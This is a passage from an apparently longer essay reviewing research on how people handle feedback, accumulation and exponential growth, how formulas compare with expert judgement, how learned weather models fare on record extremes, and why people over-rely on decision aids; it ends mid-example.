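The students had ten days, no time pressure within the game, and a bonus for profits. They played five times, with word of mouth and the need for replacements set to different strengths. Paich and Sterman compared the students' profits with those from a naive rule that targeted half the market, projected the latest growth forward, and set the price at cost plus 25%. The rule did not account for market saturation.

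The students' average profit rose from 13% of the rule's profit in the first game to 63% in the fifth, but the rule still outperformed them in 492 of the 565 games. The students did worst when word of mouth was strong and replacements were rare, which produces the sharpest boom and bust. In the hardest version they lost $121 million on average, whereas the rule made $229 million. One student kept expanding after orders had peaked and lost $475 million.

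Paich and Sterman found no sign that the students improved most in the versions with the strongest feedback, as they should have if practice had taught them how the feedback worked. The students had instead learned roughly how big the market would become. Over the five games, they raised their initial capacity goal from about 300,000 units to nearly 900,000 and paid less attention to current demand. This was a sensible way to earn more in these games, because the potential market was the same size in every version. It would be little use for the next product, whose market might be ten times larger or smaller.

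The naive rule also had an advantage, because Paich and Sterman had chosen two of its settings to maximise profit over the same five versions. It was naive more in the information it used than in how they built it. They report that their main findings also held with other measures, including profit divided by sales, which involved no rule. The finding about learning is less certain, because failing to detect a difference does not show that there was none, and five games are few for a system this complicated.

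Kampmann and Sterman (2014), in *Do Markets Mitigate Misperceptions of Feedback?*, tested whether markets correct such errors, using several ways of setting prices. Economists might expect them to, because prices change when goods are scarce and people who misjudge demand lose money. Markets improved results, but results remained well below the optimum, and more complex tasks led participants to ignore important features, especially how other participants would react. The absence of prices may therefore partly explain poor performance in Sterman's earlier games.

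### Questions about a single stock

These games combine delays, feedback and accumulation, so it is hard to tell which causes the trouble. Simpler experiments test people only on accumulation. Booth Sweeney and Sterman gave MIT graduate students a graph of the water flowing into and out of a bathtub and asked them to draw how the amount in the tub would change. Dutt and Gonzalez report in *Slope of Inflow Impacts Dynamic Decision Making* that only 36% answered correctly.

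In a related problem, participants see how many people enter and leave a department store each minute and say when the store is fullest. Suppose 10, 20, 15 and 5 people enter in four successive minutes, while 5, 8, 12 and 15 leave. A store that started empty would contain 5, 17, 20 and 10 people at the end of each minute. It is fullest after the third minute, just before departures overtake arrivals. People often choose the second minute, when the most people entered and the gap between the flows was widest. They expect the stock, the number of people in the store, to follow the same pattern as a flow.

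Cronin, Gonzalez and Sterman (2008), in *Why don't well-educated adults understand accumulation?*, call this stock-flow failure. They concluded from a series of experiments that difficulty with graphs, an unfamiliar context and a lack of motivation did not account for it, and they regard it as a basic error of reasoning. If they are right, a person can make serious mistakes even when there is no delay or feedback.

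*Stock-flow failure can be explained by task format* argues that the usual presentation may have hidden what participants understood. Cronin and colleagues had already tried bar charts, tables and text as well as line graphs, so the objection cannot rest on line graphs alone. But a table of minute-by-minute arrivals still draws attention to single moments, and someone who could reason correctly about the totals may never think of doing so. *Does Analytical Thinking Improve Understanding of Accumulation?* describes an experiment with 400 participants that tested two simple ways of prompting more careful thought. The failure recurred, though several variables influenced the answers. The evidence supports the conclusion that many educated people spontaneously give the wrong answer, but not that they are incapable of finding the right one.

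Someone who gives a wrong answer on paper may still be able to control a real tank. Dutt and Gonzalez asked 32 people to keep a simulated tank at 4 gallons for 100 periods by adding or removing water. Water also flowed in from a source outside their control, and the researchers did not tell them beforehand how that inflow would change. It rose steadily from about 2 gallons to 10 for one group and fell from 10 to about 2 for the other. Both groups learned to match their outflow to the inflow quite closely, without any lessons in accumulation.

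The group with the falling inflow found the task harder. In the first 50 periods its tank held 7.6 gallons on average, compared with 4.4 in the group with the rising inflow. Dutt and Gonzalez conclude that people find falling quantities harder to deal with than rising ones. But the falling-inflow group may also have done worse because it faced a much bigger shock at the start, before it had any experience of the controls. The tank started with 2 gallons, so a participant who did nothing in the first period would have had 12 gallons with the falling inflow and 4.08 with the rising one.

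### Doubling every three days

Exponential growth is a special case of feedback in which a quantity grows at a rate proportional to its size. Suppose an outbreak begins with 100 cases and doubles every three days. Someone who sees 100 new cases in the first three days and expects another 100 every three days will soon greatly underestimate the total.

| Day | Doubling every 3 days | First step extended in a straight line |
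|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 3 | 200 | 200 |
| 6 | 400 | 300 |
| 15 | 3,200 | 600 |
| 30 | 102,400 | 1,100 |

The two forecasts differ by only 100 cases on day 6, when there might still be time to act with little effort, but by day 30 the straight-line forecast is too low by a factor of 93.

Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria demonstrated exponential-growth bias in 1975 by asking people to continue exponential series of numbers and graphs. The participants' answers were far too low, and often two-thirds of them gave less than a tenth of the correct value. Explaining exponential growth beforehand did not help. Paich and Sterman saw a similar problem in their product game. New capacity took a year to arrive, so the students needed to plan for growth, but their capacity targets hardly responded to the growth rate even in the fifth game.

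The bias also affects how people value precautions. If a measure slows the outbreak so that cases double every six days, there will be 3,200 cases on day 30 instead of 102,400, a reduction of 97%. Someone who assumes linear growth would expect the measure to cut the total from 1,100 to 600, which may not seem enough to justify closing schools. In late March 2020, when COVID-19 was spreading rapidly in the United States, Joris Lammers and colleagues found that participants there thought of its growth as roughly linear. Participants who were told about the bias and asked to avoid it gave higher estimates of growth and expressed more support for social distancing.

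Surprisingly, instructions helped in 2020 but not in 1975. The tasks differed, and people can raise a low estimate after a warning without getting any better at calculating. Support in a survey is also weaker evidence than a change in behaviour. Real outbreaks do not grow exponentially for long, because people change their habits and the virus runs out of people to infect, so a participant who gives a low figure for next month may reasonably be expecting growth to slow. Number series avoid this ambiguity by leaving out the context, so we cannot learn from them how people would forecast a real epidemic.

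### Long practice and expertise

Most of these experiments give people little time to learn. In *Learning in Dynamic Decision Making*, however, Fu and Gonzalez had 20 people play the beer game 20 times each, so each person made 1,040 decisions. Everyone played the distributor, and a computer played the other roles by passing on the orders it received. This removed the unpredictable partners of the original game.

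The mean cost fell from 372 in the first game to 153 in the eleventh and 91 in the twentieth. Fu and Gonzalez asked half the players to think aloud in those three games and counted what they mentioned. Average references to the supply line rose from 2.1 to 6.6 per game, and remarks that involved planning ahead rose from 0.5 to 7. The players talked less about their current stock. They seem to have learned to use the information that Sterman's players had neglected.

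Fu and Gonzalez conclude that people can learn to control such systems. They reject the view that humans lack the mental capacity to do so, which they attribute to Sterman, but his 1989 work is less pessimistic. It gives the example of inexperienced drinkers, who at first drink too much because alcohol acts with a delay but usually learn to allow for it. They learn because the consequences are quick and hard to miss. By contrast, a manager who invests in machinery may leave the job before the investment turns out to be a mistake.

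It is also uncertain what the players learned. Demand followed the same sequence in every game, from 4 cases to 8, back to 4, down to 2 and up to 4 again. Only the timing of the changes varied, by up to two weeks. Fu and Gonzalez give "I know that the demand is going to increase in a few weeks" as an example of planning, but a player who remembered the last game could say the same. Paich and Sterman's students also improved by remembering. Fu and Gonzalez's players paid growing attention to the supply line, which suggests that they also understood the delays better. A final game with an entirely different pattern of demand would have helped to separate understanding from memory, but Fu and Gonzalez report no such test.

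Fu and Gonzalez had a second group of 20 people play the same game without seeing the details of the other players' stocks and costs. The screen still showed the supply line, the player's own stock and the relevant demand. This group's mean cost in its first game was 218, compared with 372 for the first group, and the two groups reached about the same level only after ten games. Beginners therefore perform poorly partly because they don't know where to look, which is easier to correct than an inability to reason about delays. *Experimental Economics and Supply-Chain Management*, a survey of beer-game experiments, found that players generally gave the supply line too little weight. It suggested that firms might help their managers by sharing data on stocks and sales and by shortening delays.

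Fu and Gonzalez also point to air traffic controllers, who handle complex dynamic systems effectively every day. This is good evidence that people can learn to do so. But controllers are a selected group with long training, and they see the results of most instructions within minutes. They also work with radar, fixed procedures and colleagues, so their success does not show how well they would judge the same traffic unaided. A public health official facing a new epidemic has few of these advantages and may be closer to a student playing the beer game for the first time.

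## Records of forecasts by people, formulas and learned models

In the beer game and the product-launch game, a rule of a few lines usually did better than the players. But the games were artificial, and the researchers had tuned the rules to them. Real forecasts allow a fairer test, because a person and a formula can predict the same outcome from the same information, and researchers can later check both against what happened. Psychologists have compared the two this way since the 1920s, mostly on predictions about individual people. Weather services now score physics-based and learned models every day. Formulas and learned models have done well on average, but in weather forecasting, a model that does better on average can still do worse in an emergency.

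### Parole, grades and diagnoses

In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess published a study of 3,000 prisoners paroled in Illinois. He took 21 facts about each prisoner, such as age and number of previous offences, and counted those that experts considered favourable. Three prison psychiatrists made their own predictions. Grove and Meehl (1996) recount in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* that the psychiatrists were slightly better than the count at predicting who would succeed on parole and much worse at predicting who would fail. They also left many cases undecided, whereas the count gave a prediction for every prisoner.

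Later studies gave the human judges more information. Sarbin (1943) compared college counsellors with an equation that predicted first-year grades from an aptitude test and the student's high-school record. The counsellors had both of these, along with personality and interest tests, an eight-page form about the student's life, and an interview. Their predictions were about as accurate as the equation's for female students and less accurate for male students.

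The largest gap in accuracy between formulas and people in these early studies came from psychiatry. Wittman (1941) built a scale of 30 ratings to predict how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. The results for her five outcome groups imply that the scale was right for about 81% of 343 patients and the psychiatric staff for about 45%. The hospital's therapy staff also judged the outcomes, which probably made the psychiatrists look better than they were. But many of the 30 ratings were clinical impressions, so the scale partly added up what psychiatrists had noticed.

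In a 1954 book, the University of Minnesota psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies comparing clinicians' predictions with statistical ones. After other researchers corrected an error in a study he had counted in the clinicians' favor, the statistical method was at least as good as the clinicians in every study. Grove and Meehl later collected 136 studies with 617 comparisons, on subjects from medical diagnosis to business failure. They counted a difference only if it was at least as large as the difference between 50% and 60% correct. By that standard, the formula did better in 64 studies, the clinicians did better in 8, and the two were roughly tied in the other 64.

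In *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, the full report of this analysis, Grove, Zald and colleagues put the formulas' average advantage in accuracy at about 10%. That is modest, and with so many ties, a clinic that switched to a formula might not notice any improvement. The stronger argument for formulas is that they rarely did worse and usually cost less. In most studies the clinicians had all the formula's information and more, and they never had less. Their experience and training made little difference to the comparison. The eight studies in which clinicians did better had no obvious common feature, so Grove and Meehl could not name a field in which a clinician was the better choice.

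They excluded comparisons in which clinicians could decline to predict but the formula had to predict for everyone, because the clinicians could have avoided the hardest cases. This made the comparison fair, but it left out experts' useful ability to recognise when a case is too strange to judge. A formula of this kind cannot do that, and will produce a number even for a case unlike all those used to build it.

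### Why crude sums do well

Dawes (1979) showed in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* that the formulas' success depends little on finding the best weight for each piece of information. He compared several ways of making the same predictions in five studies. The table gives the correlation between prediction and outcome, where 0 means no straight-line relationship and 1 a perfect one.

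| Prediction | Judges | Model of the judge | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Students' grades, Illinois judges | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Students' grades, Oregon judges | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Value of an ellipse | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | not given |

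Researchers build a model of a judge by fitting a weighted sum to the judge's own predictions, then use the sum in the judge's place. Although its weights come only from those predictions, the model predicted better than the judges in all five studies. The usual explanation is that the model keeps the judge's general policy and removes the variation in how the judge applies it. For example, a person may weigh the same test score differently after lunch or after seeing an exceptionally good candidate.

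Dawes and his colleague Bernard Corrigan then tested whether the judges' weights were worth keeping. They set only the direction of each variable's effect, for example that higher test scores are better, and had a computer choose the size of the weights at random. On average, 10,000 such models did about as well as the models of the judges. Equal weights did better still. In three of the four studies with results for fitted weights, equal weights also beat those, because a fitted formula picks up chance patterns in the sample. Dawes recommends having at least 15 or 20 past cases per variable before choosing fitted weights over equal ones.

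Weights matter little because someone who scores high on everything ranks near the top under almost any positive weighting. If two unrelated variables, X and Y, are measured on the same scale, the sums X + 2Y and 2X + Y give double weight to different variables but still correlate at 0.80.

Experts remain necessary, because someone has to choose the variables and know whether each one raises or lowers the prediction. Dawes describes a study in which doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded features of each and then rated the overall severity. These ratings had almost no correlation with how long the patients lived. A formula that combined the features the same doctors had recorded did predict survival, so the doctors had seen the relevant signs but had not combined them well.

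The figures for faculty ratings are less reliable than they look in the table. Dawes could compare the admissions committee's judgments with later ratings for only 23 of the 111 students. The comparison also leaves out every applicant the committee rejected, so if the committee correctly turned away the weakest, the 0.19 does not reflect that success. Other rows do not have this problem, and none of the Illinois or Oregon judges predicted students' grades better than equal weights did.

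### The price of inconsistency

Yu and Kuncel (2020), in *Pushing the Limits for Judgmental Consistency*, use an equation called the lens model to separate a judge's knowledge from the judge's consistency:

$$r_a = G R_e R_s + C\sqrt{(1-R_e^2)(1-R_s^2)}$$

Here $r_a$ is the correlation between judgements and outcomes. $R_e$ measures how well the best weighted sum could predict the outcome. $G$ measures how closely the judge's policy matches that sum, and $R_s$ measures how consistently the judge applies the policy. $C$ stands for valid knowledge that no weighted sum captures, such as a warning sign that matters only in combination with another.

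Suppose $R_e$ is 0.6, $G$ is 0.9 and $R_s$ is 0.7, and the judge has no extra knowledge. The judge's accuracy is then 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.7, or about 0.38. A formula that applies the same policy with perfect consistency reaches 0.54 through consistency alone. To match the formula without becoming more consistent, the judge would need a $C$ of about 0.28. Yu and Kuncel cite earlier research using the equation, in which this extra knowledge was usually very small.

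Yu and Kuncel tested how much consistency matters, using the records of 847 candidates for management jobs at two companies. Psychologists with doctorates had rated each candidate on seven qualities, including leadership and communication, and had then given an overall rating. Yu and Kuncel had a computer combine the same seven ratings with random positive weights, and compared the results with supervisors' later ratings of job performance. One version used a single set of random weights for all the candidates, while the other drew new weights for each candidate and so followed no consistent policy.

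The single sets of random weights reliably outperformed the experts. In two of the three samples, the experts' accuracy fell within the range that the computer achieved with no policy, and in the third it was near the bottom of the range for a fixed random policy. The computer was working from the psychologists' own seven ratings, so these results don't show that they lacked skill. Their last step, combining the seven ratings into one number, added nothing. A company could improve that step without AI by adding up the ratings, or by averaging several experts' overall judgements so that their inconsistencies partly cancel.

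### Ranking cases and predicting amounts

These results strongly support using simple formulas in hiring and diagnosis. Dawes states that simple sums work when a higher value of each variable always predicts more of the outcome, whatever the values of the other variables. How far the results apply to reservoirs and epidemics depends on whether this condition holds there. Rainfall usually meets it as a predictor of flood risk, but not as a predictor of harvest size, because both drought and flooding ruin crops.

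A simple sum can closely track an outcome even when the relationship is nonlinear. In the last study in the table, the experimenters calculated the value of each ellipse by multiplying its size, shape and shade in pairs and adding the products, so the effect of each variable depended on the other two. An equal-weight sum of the three variables still correlated at 0.97 with the true values, because increasing any of them always raised the value.

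But predictions can correlate highly with the outcome and still be wrong about the amounts by a wide margin. In the reservoir with the spillway, shortfalls of 10, 20 and 40 million cubic metres led to spills of 0, 2.5 and 10 million. An operator who knew only the middle case might assume that spill is always an eighth of the shortfall. Those predictions would have a correlation of 0.996 with the actual spills, yet the prediction for the largest shortfall would be 5 million, half the true amount. Dawes defends correlation on the grounds that most social choices are about picking the best from a set, such as the best applicants. This is a good defence for admissions, but not for dams, because people downstream need to know how much water is coming.

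An expert may know something that the formula does not. For example, an operator who has seen that a gate is jammed should ignore a recommendation that assumes it will open. Many professionals conclude that they should use both methods, but Grove and Meehl reject this compromise as evasive because anyone deciding a particular case must combine the facts in one way or another. Occasional overrides can still help. In a choice between two options, they improve accuracy if more than half of them are right, but professionals are poorly placed to know how often their own overrides are right.

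Dawes describes a waiter who expects a table to tip badly, serves it less attentively and receives a small tip. The waiter's prediction helped cause the result that confirmed it. An admissions officer has a similar experience when a favoured candidate flourishes partly because the programme is good. Dawes advises clinicians to write down their predictions in advance and keep score. Few professions do this systematically, and weather forecasting is the main exception.

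### Learned weather models in daily use

Weather is unusually well suited to learned models. The training data for 1979 to 2017 contain about 57,000 snapshots of the global atmosphere, taken every six hours, whereas the grade predictions in Dawes's table concerned 90 students. The laws of physics did not change in that time, a one-day forecast can be checked the next day, and issuing a forecast does not alter the weather.

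The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) put a learned model called AIFS into operation on 25 February 2025 and an ensemble version on 1 July. Both run alongside its physics-based system, the IFS. Haiden and Chevallier report in *Forecast performance 2025* that the learned versions are more accurate on most measures, both near the ground and higher in the atmosphere. Their errors several days ahead are typically 5–15% smaller. For rain and snow the improvement is about 10%, so a learned forecast is about as good as a physics-based one made half a day to a day later.

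AIFS overtook a physics-based model, the IFS, that was still improving. ECMWF had upgraded the IFS in November 2024, which brought the largest gain in its upper-air ensemble scores from a single upgrade since 2011. The upgrade also cut the number of large errors in near-surface temperature and wind in the northern extratropics by about 10%.

AIFS also makes fewer large temperature errors than the IFS, especially in still winter weather. ECMWF's technical advisory committee, which represents the national weather services that use the forecasts, noted that learned forecasts change less from one run to the next. It also found that their advantage in wind forecasts is greater over flat land than over complex terrain.

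Tropical cyclones are the main exception in these results. AIFS predicts their positions substantially better than the IFS but generally makes larger errors in their intensity, because it tends to make storms too weak. An emergency manager using AIFS may therefore have a better idea of where a storm will strike but underestimate the damage. ECMWF's general scores do not show this problem, because intense cyclones cover a very small part of the globe and occur on few days.

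### Heat, cold and wind beyond the record

Cyclones are one case of the wider question of how learned models forecast weather more extreme than any in their training data. Earlier evidence came mostly from single events and was inconsistent. The learned model GraphCast predicted Dubai's unprecedented 2024 rainfall well. Learned models also did well on a North American winter storm in 2021, but they did worse than ECMWF's physics-based model on the Pacific Northwest heatwave that year. A few such events cannot show whether the models have a general weakness.

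In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) compared GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi with HRES, the high-resolution single forecast from ECMWF's physics-based system. At each of 244,450 points on land outside Antarctica, they found the highest temperature, lowest temperature and strongest wind for each calendar month over the years 1979 to 2017. Any reading in the test year that went beyond these limits counted as a record. Because the limits are monthly, an exceptionally mild January day can count as a heat record.

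The 2020 data contain 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. The heat records include readings from the Siberian heatwave early in the year and the August heatwave in the United States. Each record is a single reading rather than a separate event, so one heatwave that covers a thousand grid points for three days appears thousands of times. The evidence therefore comes from far fewer independent events than there are records, a limitation that Zhang and colleagues acknowledge.

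Over all readings in 2020, GraphCast and FuXi forecast temperature better than HRES at most ranges, and all three learned models forecast wind better at nearly all ranges. But for record heat, cold and wind, HRES had smaller errors than every learned model at almost all ranges. The gap was widest in forecasts for the next few days, when warnings are fairly certain and people can still act on them, and it narrowed after about five days.

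The learned models forecast record heat as too cool, record cold as too warm, and record winds as too weak. In forecasts two days ahead, their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the event broke the record. For cold records, the errors of HRES stayed nearly constant as that margin grew. For heat and wind records, HRES had a mild tendency to underestimate, much weaker than that of the learned models.

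A model with a ceiling would produce this pattern. Suppose a model's training data for a certain place contains no temperature above 40°C, and the model never forecasts one. If the temperature reaches 41°C, the forecast is at least one degree too low, and if it reaches 45°C, at least five. Zhang and colleagues describe the ceiling in the real models as implicit and soft, so forecasts can exceed the old record but are increasingly unlikely to do so by larger margins. A physics-based model calculates temperature from the movement of air and heat, using equations that do not include the local record.

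The learned models also forecast too few records. A warning service that issued alerts only when such a model predicted a record would have missed many records. HRES forecast roughly the right number, with slightly too many heat records at short range. To check whether this came with more false alarms, Zhang and colleagues varied the threshold at which a forecast counted as predicting a record. For the same share of records caught, HRES gave fewer false alarms than the learned models.

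### Objections to testing only on records

Evaluating forecasts only on days when a record was broken can make a bad forecaster look good. Someone who predicted record heat every day would score very well on those days despite being useless on all the others. Statisticians call this the forecaster's dilemma. To address this, Zhang and colleagues also selected cases in which the operational version of GraphCast and HRES had both forecast a record, whether or not one occurred, and found that HRES still performed better.

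The reference data could also have distorted the result. Researchers usually score learned models against ERA5, the reconstruction of past weather that the models were trained on, and HRES against ECMWF's own estimate of conditions at the start of each forecast. When the team scored HRES and the operational versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather against that estimate, the ranking did not change. It also held in 2018, across seasons and climate zones, and with a different definition of a record that used a moving 31-day window.

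Two features of the test favoured the learned models. They started from ERA5 data, which include observations from up to nine hours after the forecast begins, compared with three hours for HRES. The version of GraphCast in the 2020 test was also trained on data up to 2019, so its training data may have included weather beyond some of the 1979–2017 limits.

The result does not cover rainfall, which Zhang and colleagues left out because ERA5's rainfall record has large regional errors. This is a serious omission for anyone concerned with floods. In *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts*, Kyle Hilburn, a researcher at Colorado State University, told Tandon (2026) that extreme rainfall is an important area for future work.

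### How a better average hides a worse forecast

A model can forecast better than another over a whole year yet worse whenever a record is broken, because records are so rare. At two readings a day, each point on land had 732 readings in 2020, and on average fewer than one of them was a heat record. Some places had many and others had none.

The table compares two invented models for one such place. Model A is slightly better than Model B on ordinary readings but much worse on the single record-breaking reading. The last column gives the root-mean-square error, the score Zhang and colleagues use. It squares the errors before averaging them, which gives large errors extra weight.

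| | Error on 731 ordinary readings | Error on 1 record reading | Score for the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1.9°C | 5.0°C | 1.91°C |
| Model B | 2.0°C | 3.0°C | 2.00°C |

Model A scores much better, even though the score penalises large errors. Model B would score better only if the place had at least 18 record readings in the year. Someone who followed both models daily and learned from experience which to trust would also choose Model A, and would discover its weakness on record readings only when one occurred, which is when accuracy matters most.

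A separate score for dangerous conditions would show the difference, but it needs enough dangerous cases to be reliable. Zhang and colleagues got enough by pooling data from land areas worldwide. A town with its own flood model, or a hospital with its own software, has no such pool and may wait decades for the few cases that would show how its system fails.

### Agreement between models

Zhang and colleagues warn that checking several learned models for disagreement may not reveal a forecast failure. When one model forecast a record, the others were more likely to forecast it too. They interpret this as a sign that the models make errors on the same events, and suggest common training data as a cause.

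The correlation alone is weak evidence for that interpretation, because two accurate models would also agree with each other. It is more convincing that the errors were in the same direction. All three learned models underestimated the extremes, and the larger the record, the more they underestimated it, so averaging their forecasts would not cancel the errors. Three forecasts of 39°C from models trained on the same four decades are therefore much less reassuring than three independent forecasts of 39°C.

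The same reasoning applies to human experts, who may have read the same textbooks. But averaging several experts, as Yu and Kuncel suggest, works because much of their error is inconsistency, which differs from person to person. Averaging the learned models would preserve their error on records, because that error is consistent. Consistency helps a formula when its policy is roughly right for the case, but makes it repeat the same error whenever the policy is wrong.

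### Newer models

Leonardo Olivetti, a researcher at Uppsala University who was not involved in the study, told Tandon that its three learned models belong to an "older generation". Each produces a single forecast, whereas many newer models produce an ensemble. The study did not test how AIFS, ECMWF's current learned model, handles records.

Ensembles should do better. Developers usually train a single-forecast model to minimise its squared error, so its best forecast is the average of the possible outcomes. If the temperature is equally likely to reach 36°C or 44°C, that forecast is 40°C, even though neither outcome is 40°C. An ensemble can show 44°C in half of its members. Sebastian Engelke, one of Zhang's co-authors, told Tandon that models of this kind are more likely to capture record-breaking extremes.

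But averaging is probably only part of the problem. It should do the most harm at long range, when the possible outcomes are far apart, yet the learned models fell furthest behind HRES at short range. This suggests that the models have difficulty going beyond their training data, and an ensemble trained on the same decades of weather would too. Zhang and colleagues expect newer models to face similar difficulties for this reason, but in May 2026 they were still evaluating those models.

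More varied training data may help learned models forecast extremes. Zhang and colleagues cite tests in which FourCastNet, another learned model, forecast strong tropical cyclones much better when its training data included such storms. Physics-based models can simulate plausible extremes that have never occurred, and developers could add these simulations to the training data. GraphCast's success with the Dubai rainfall suggests that a model can sometimes learn from similar events in other regions. Developers can also combine learned components with physical equations, which still apply in conditions missing from the training data.

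For now, KIT's *Physics-based Weather Models More Reliable Than AI for Extreme Events* (2026), a press release from Zhang's institute, recommends running both kinds of model and not relying on AI alone for high-risk uses. Running both is expensive because physics-based forecasts need far more computing power, and their lower everyday scores make them tempting to cut to save money. Running both also has a benefit that ordinary scores do not measure. When a physics-based model forecasts a heat record and the learned models forecast temperatures just below it, the forecaster knows which kind has been more accurate in such cases.

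## Theories of why people over-rely on decision aids

Most users of decision aids have only one aid and must decide for themselves when to doubt it, unlike a forecaster who can look closer when two kinds of weather model disagree. Researchers have offered several explanations of why people doubt too little. Users may lose the skill to check the aid, turn their attention to other work, trust the aid more than it deserves, or find that checking is not worth the effort. These explanations are hard to tell apart because they all predict that people will check a reliable aid less. However, they call for different remedies, and if the last is right, heavy reliance may not be a mistake.

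### Watching a machine that rarely fails

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is about industrial plants in which a computer runs the process and an operator takes over when something goes wrong. Engineers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, who also has to watch the computer.

Taking over from an automated system requires skills that fade without use. An experienced operator can move a process to a new setting with a few actions, while a beginner makes it swing around the target, as the beer-game players did. An operator who has spent years watching a computer do this may have lost the skill. Operators also need to know the current state of the process. Those who controlled plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, but there is rarely that much time in an emergency.

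Bainbridge cites vigilance experiments which found that even highly motivated people cannot pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An alarm can alert operators to problems, but then someone has to notice when the alarm stops working.

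If a company installs a computer because human judgement is inadequate, even a skilled and attentive operator has no good basis for deciding which of the computer's decisions to accept. Bainbridge calls this an "impossible task". That description is too strong for many decision aids, because a person can be less accurate than an aid overall and still spot a misplaced decimal point. It is more convincing when the aid's errors look just like its correct answers.

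Bainbridge bases her argument on other people's studies, and the evidence that skills fade and vigilance fails is stronger than the evidence for her argument as a whole. Her argument also does not fully explain overreliance, since people who cannot check an aid could just as well reject it. She knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present on the night shift to keep operators from switching to manual control.

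### Attention and trust

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed studies of complacency and automation bias and concluded that attention plays a part in both. Researchers had usually treated the two as separate problems. Complacency appears when people have manual tasks that compete with the automated one for their attention. On this view, users can miss a failure without believing that the aid is infallible, because they have moved their attention to work that seems to need it more.

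The attention theory explains errors from missing advice more easily than errors from wrong advice. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, link the first to complacency and the second to automation bias. When an aid fails to warn of a problem, a busy user may miss it because they weren't looking. But a user who follows a wrong recommendation has looked at it, so inattention explains the error only if the user neglected the other evidence.

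People sometimes rely less on a computer when they are busier, which is the opposite of what the attention theory would predict. Bainbridge quotes a 1972 paper by Sinaiko in which people and a computer shared the job of assigning tasks. When there was little to do, people let the computer make most of the assignments, but when they were busy they overrode it much more often. Bainbridge took this as a sign that people's view of the computer's abilities also matters.

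Lee and See argue that people rely on trust when a system is too complex to understand fully, much as a manager trusts an employee whose work nobody can supervise directly. This is sensible as long as their trust matches the system's competence. But trust also depends on reputation, gossip and feeling. Lee and See cite research in which software that used phrases such as "You should definitely do this" appealed to dominant users, while "Perhaps you should do this" appealed to submissive ones, although the wording did not indicate whether the advice was right.

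People may also trust a whole system when only part of it deserves trust. A forecaster who has learned that ECMWF's AIFS model predicts the paths of cyclones well might wrongly assume that it predicts their strength equally well. Lee and See call the ability to make such distinctions functional specificity.

In Lee and See's account, trust and reliance form a loop, because what people see of an aid's performance while using it affects how much they trust it. Someone who stops checking the aid will see fewer of its errors and so has less reason to start checking again. The theory has an advantage over Bainbridge's because it covers underreliance as well as overreliance. However, it is hard to refute, because when people rely on an aid they distrust, Lee and See can attribute this to workload, self-confidence or lack of time.

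### When checking does not pay

Not checking a decision aid can be a reasonable choice, though these theories treat it as a failure. Suppose an aid is right 95% of the time, and a user who checks its answers corrects half of the errors but wrongly overturns 2% of the correct answers. In 1,000 cases, checking corrects 25 errors and introduces 19, a net gain of six correct answers. The gain is larger if the system changes regime, meaning that it begins to behave differently, as a river does after a fire has stripped the hills above it. If the aid's accuracy falls to 60%, the same checking corrects 200 errors and introduces 12, a net gain of 188.

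| | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Aid's answers that are right | 950 | 600 |
| Errors the user corrects | 25 | 200 |
| Right answers the user overturns | 19 | 12 |
| Final answers that are right | 956 | 788 |

Before the change, checking raises accuracy only from 95% to 95.6%. If each check takes three minutes, the user spends 50 hours checking 1,000 answers to get six more right. Unless errors have very serious consequences, it makes sense to stop checking. After the change, the same checking raises accuracy from 60% to 78.8%, but by then the user has learned that checking isn't worth the time.

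If the aid's accuracy is $p$, the user catches a share $d$ of its errors and overturns a share $f$ of its right answers, the gain from checking is

$$(1-p)d - pf.$$

With the figures in the table, checking stops improving this user's results when the aid's accuracy reaches about 96.2%. Above that, checking makes the results worse.

Experience would make the user even less inclined to check, because before the change the user overrules the aid in 44 of 1,000 cases and is wrong in 19 of them. After the change, the user overrules it in 212 of 1,000 cases, and 94% of those overrides are right. Someone who still checked 50 cases now and then would expect about two disagreements before the change and about eleven after it. Occasional checks therefore do more than correct errors. They can also reveal that the aid has become less reliable, which a user who has stopped checking would miss.

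The same reasoning holds if the unusual conditions come and go. If they applied in one case in 100, checking every case would raise accuracy by about 0.8 percentage points on average. A user who thinks a check is worth the effort only if it adds at least one point would do best never to check, unless there is some way to recognise the unusual cases. Urging such a user to be more careful would be poor advice, and a warning that conditions had changed would be far more useful.

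The example optimistically assumes that the user spots errors as well after the change as before it. A user whose experience also predates the change might catch only a tenth of the errors, in which case checking would raise accuracy only from 60% to 62.8%.

People do not always rely on decision aids sensibly. A researcher told Krass, a writer for MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy, that people who use classification algorithms consistently fail to combine the algorithm's prediction with their own information in the optimal way. To find out how much of a user's error is unreasonable, researchers need to know what a reasonable user would have done.

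### Poor reliance and poor information

People may follow bad advice because they are too ready to follow any advice, or because they can't tell which advice is bad. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) separates these two causes. It defines reliance as the probability that a person follows the aid, and compares the person with a rational decision-maker who has the same information. The rational decision-maker is first scored with no constraints, which gives the best possible score, and then scored again when forced to follow the aid as often as the person did. The difference between these two scores is the loss from relying too much or too little. If the person scores lower than the constrained decision-maker, that additional loss comes from failing to tell good advice from bad.

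In a numerical example, dam operators receive 100 forecasts, and for each one they can follow the aid or use their own judgement.

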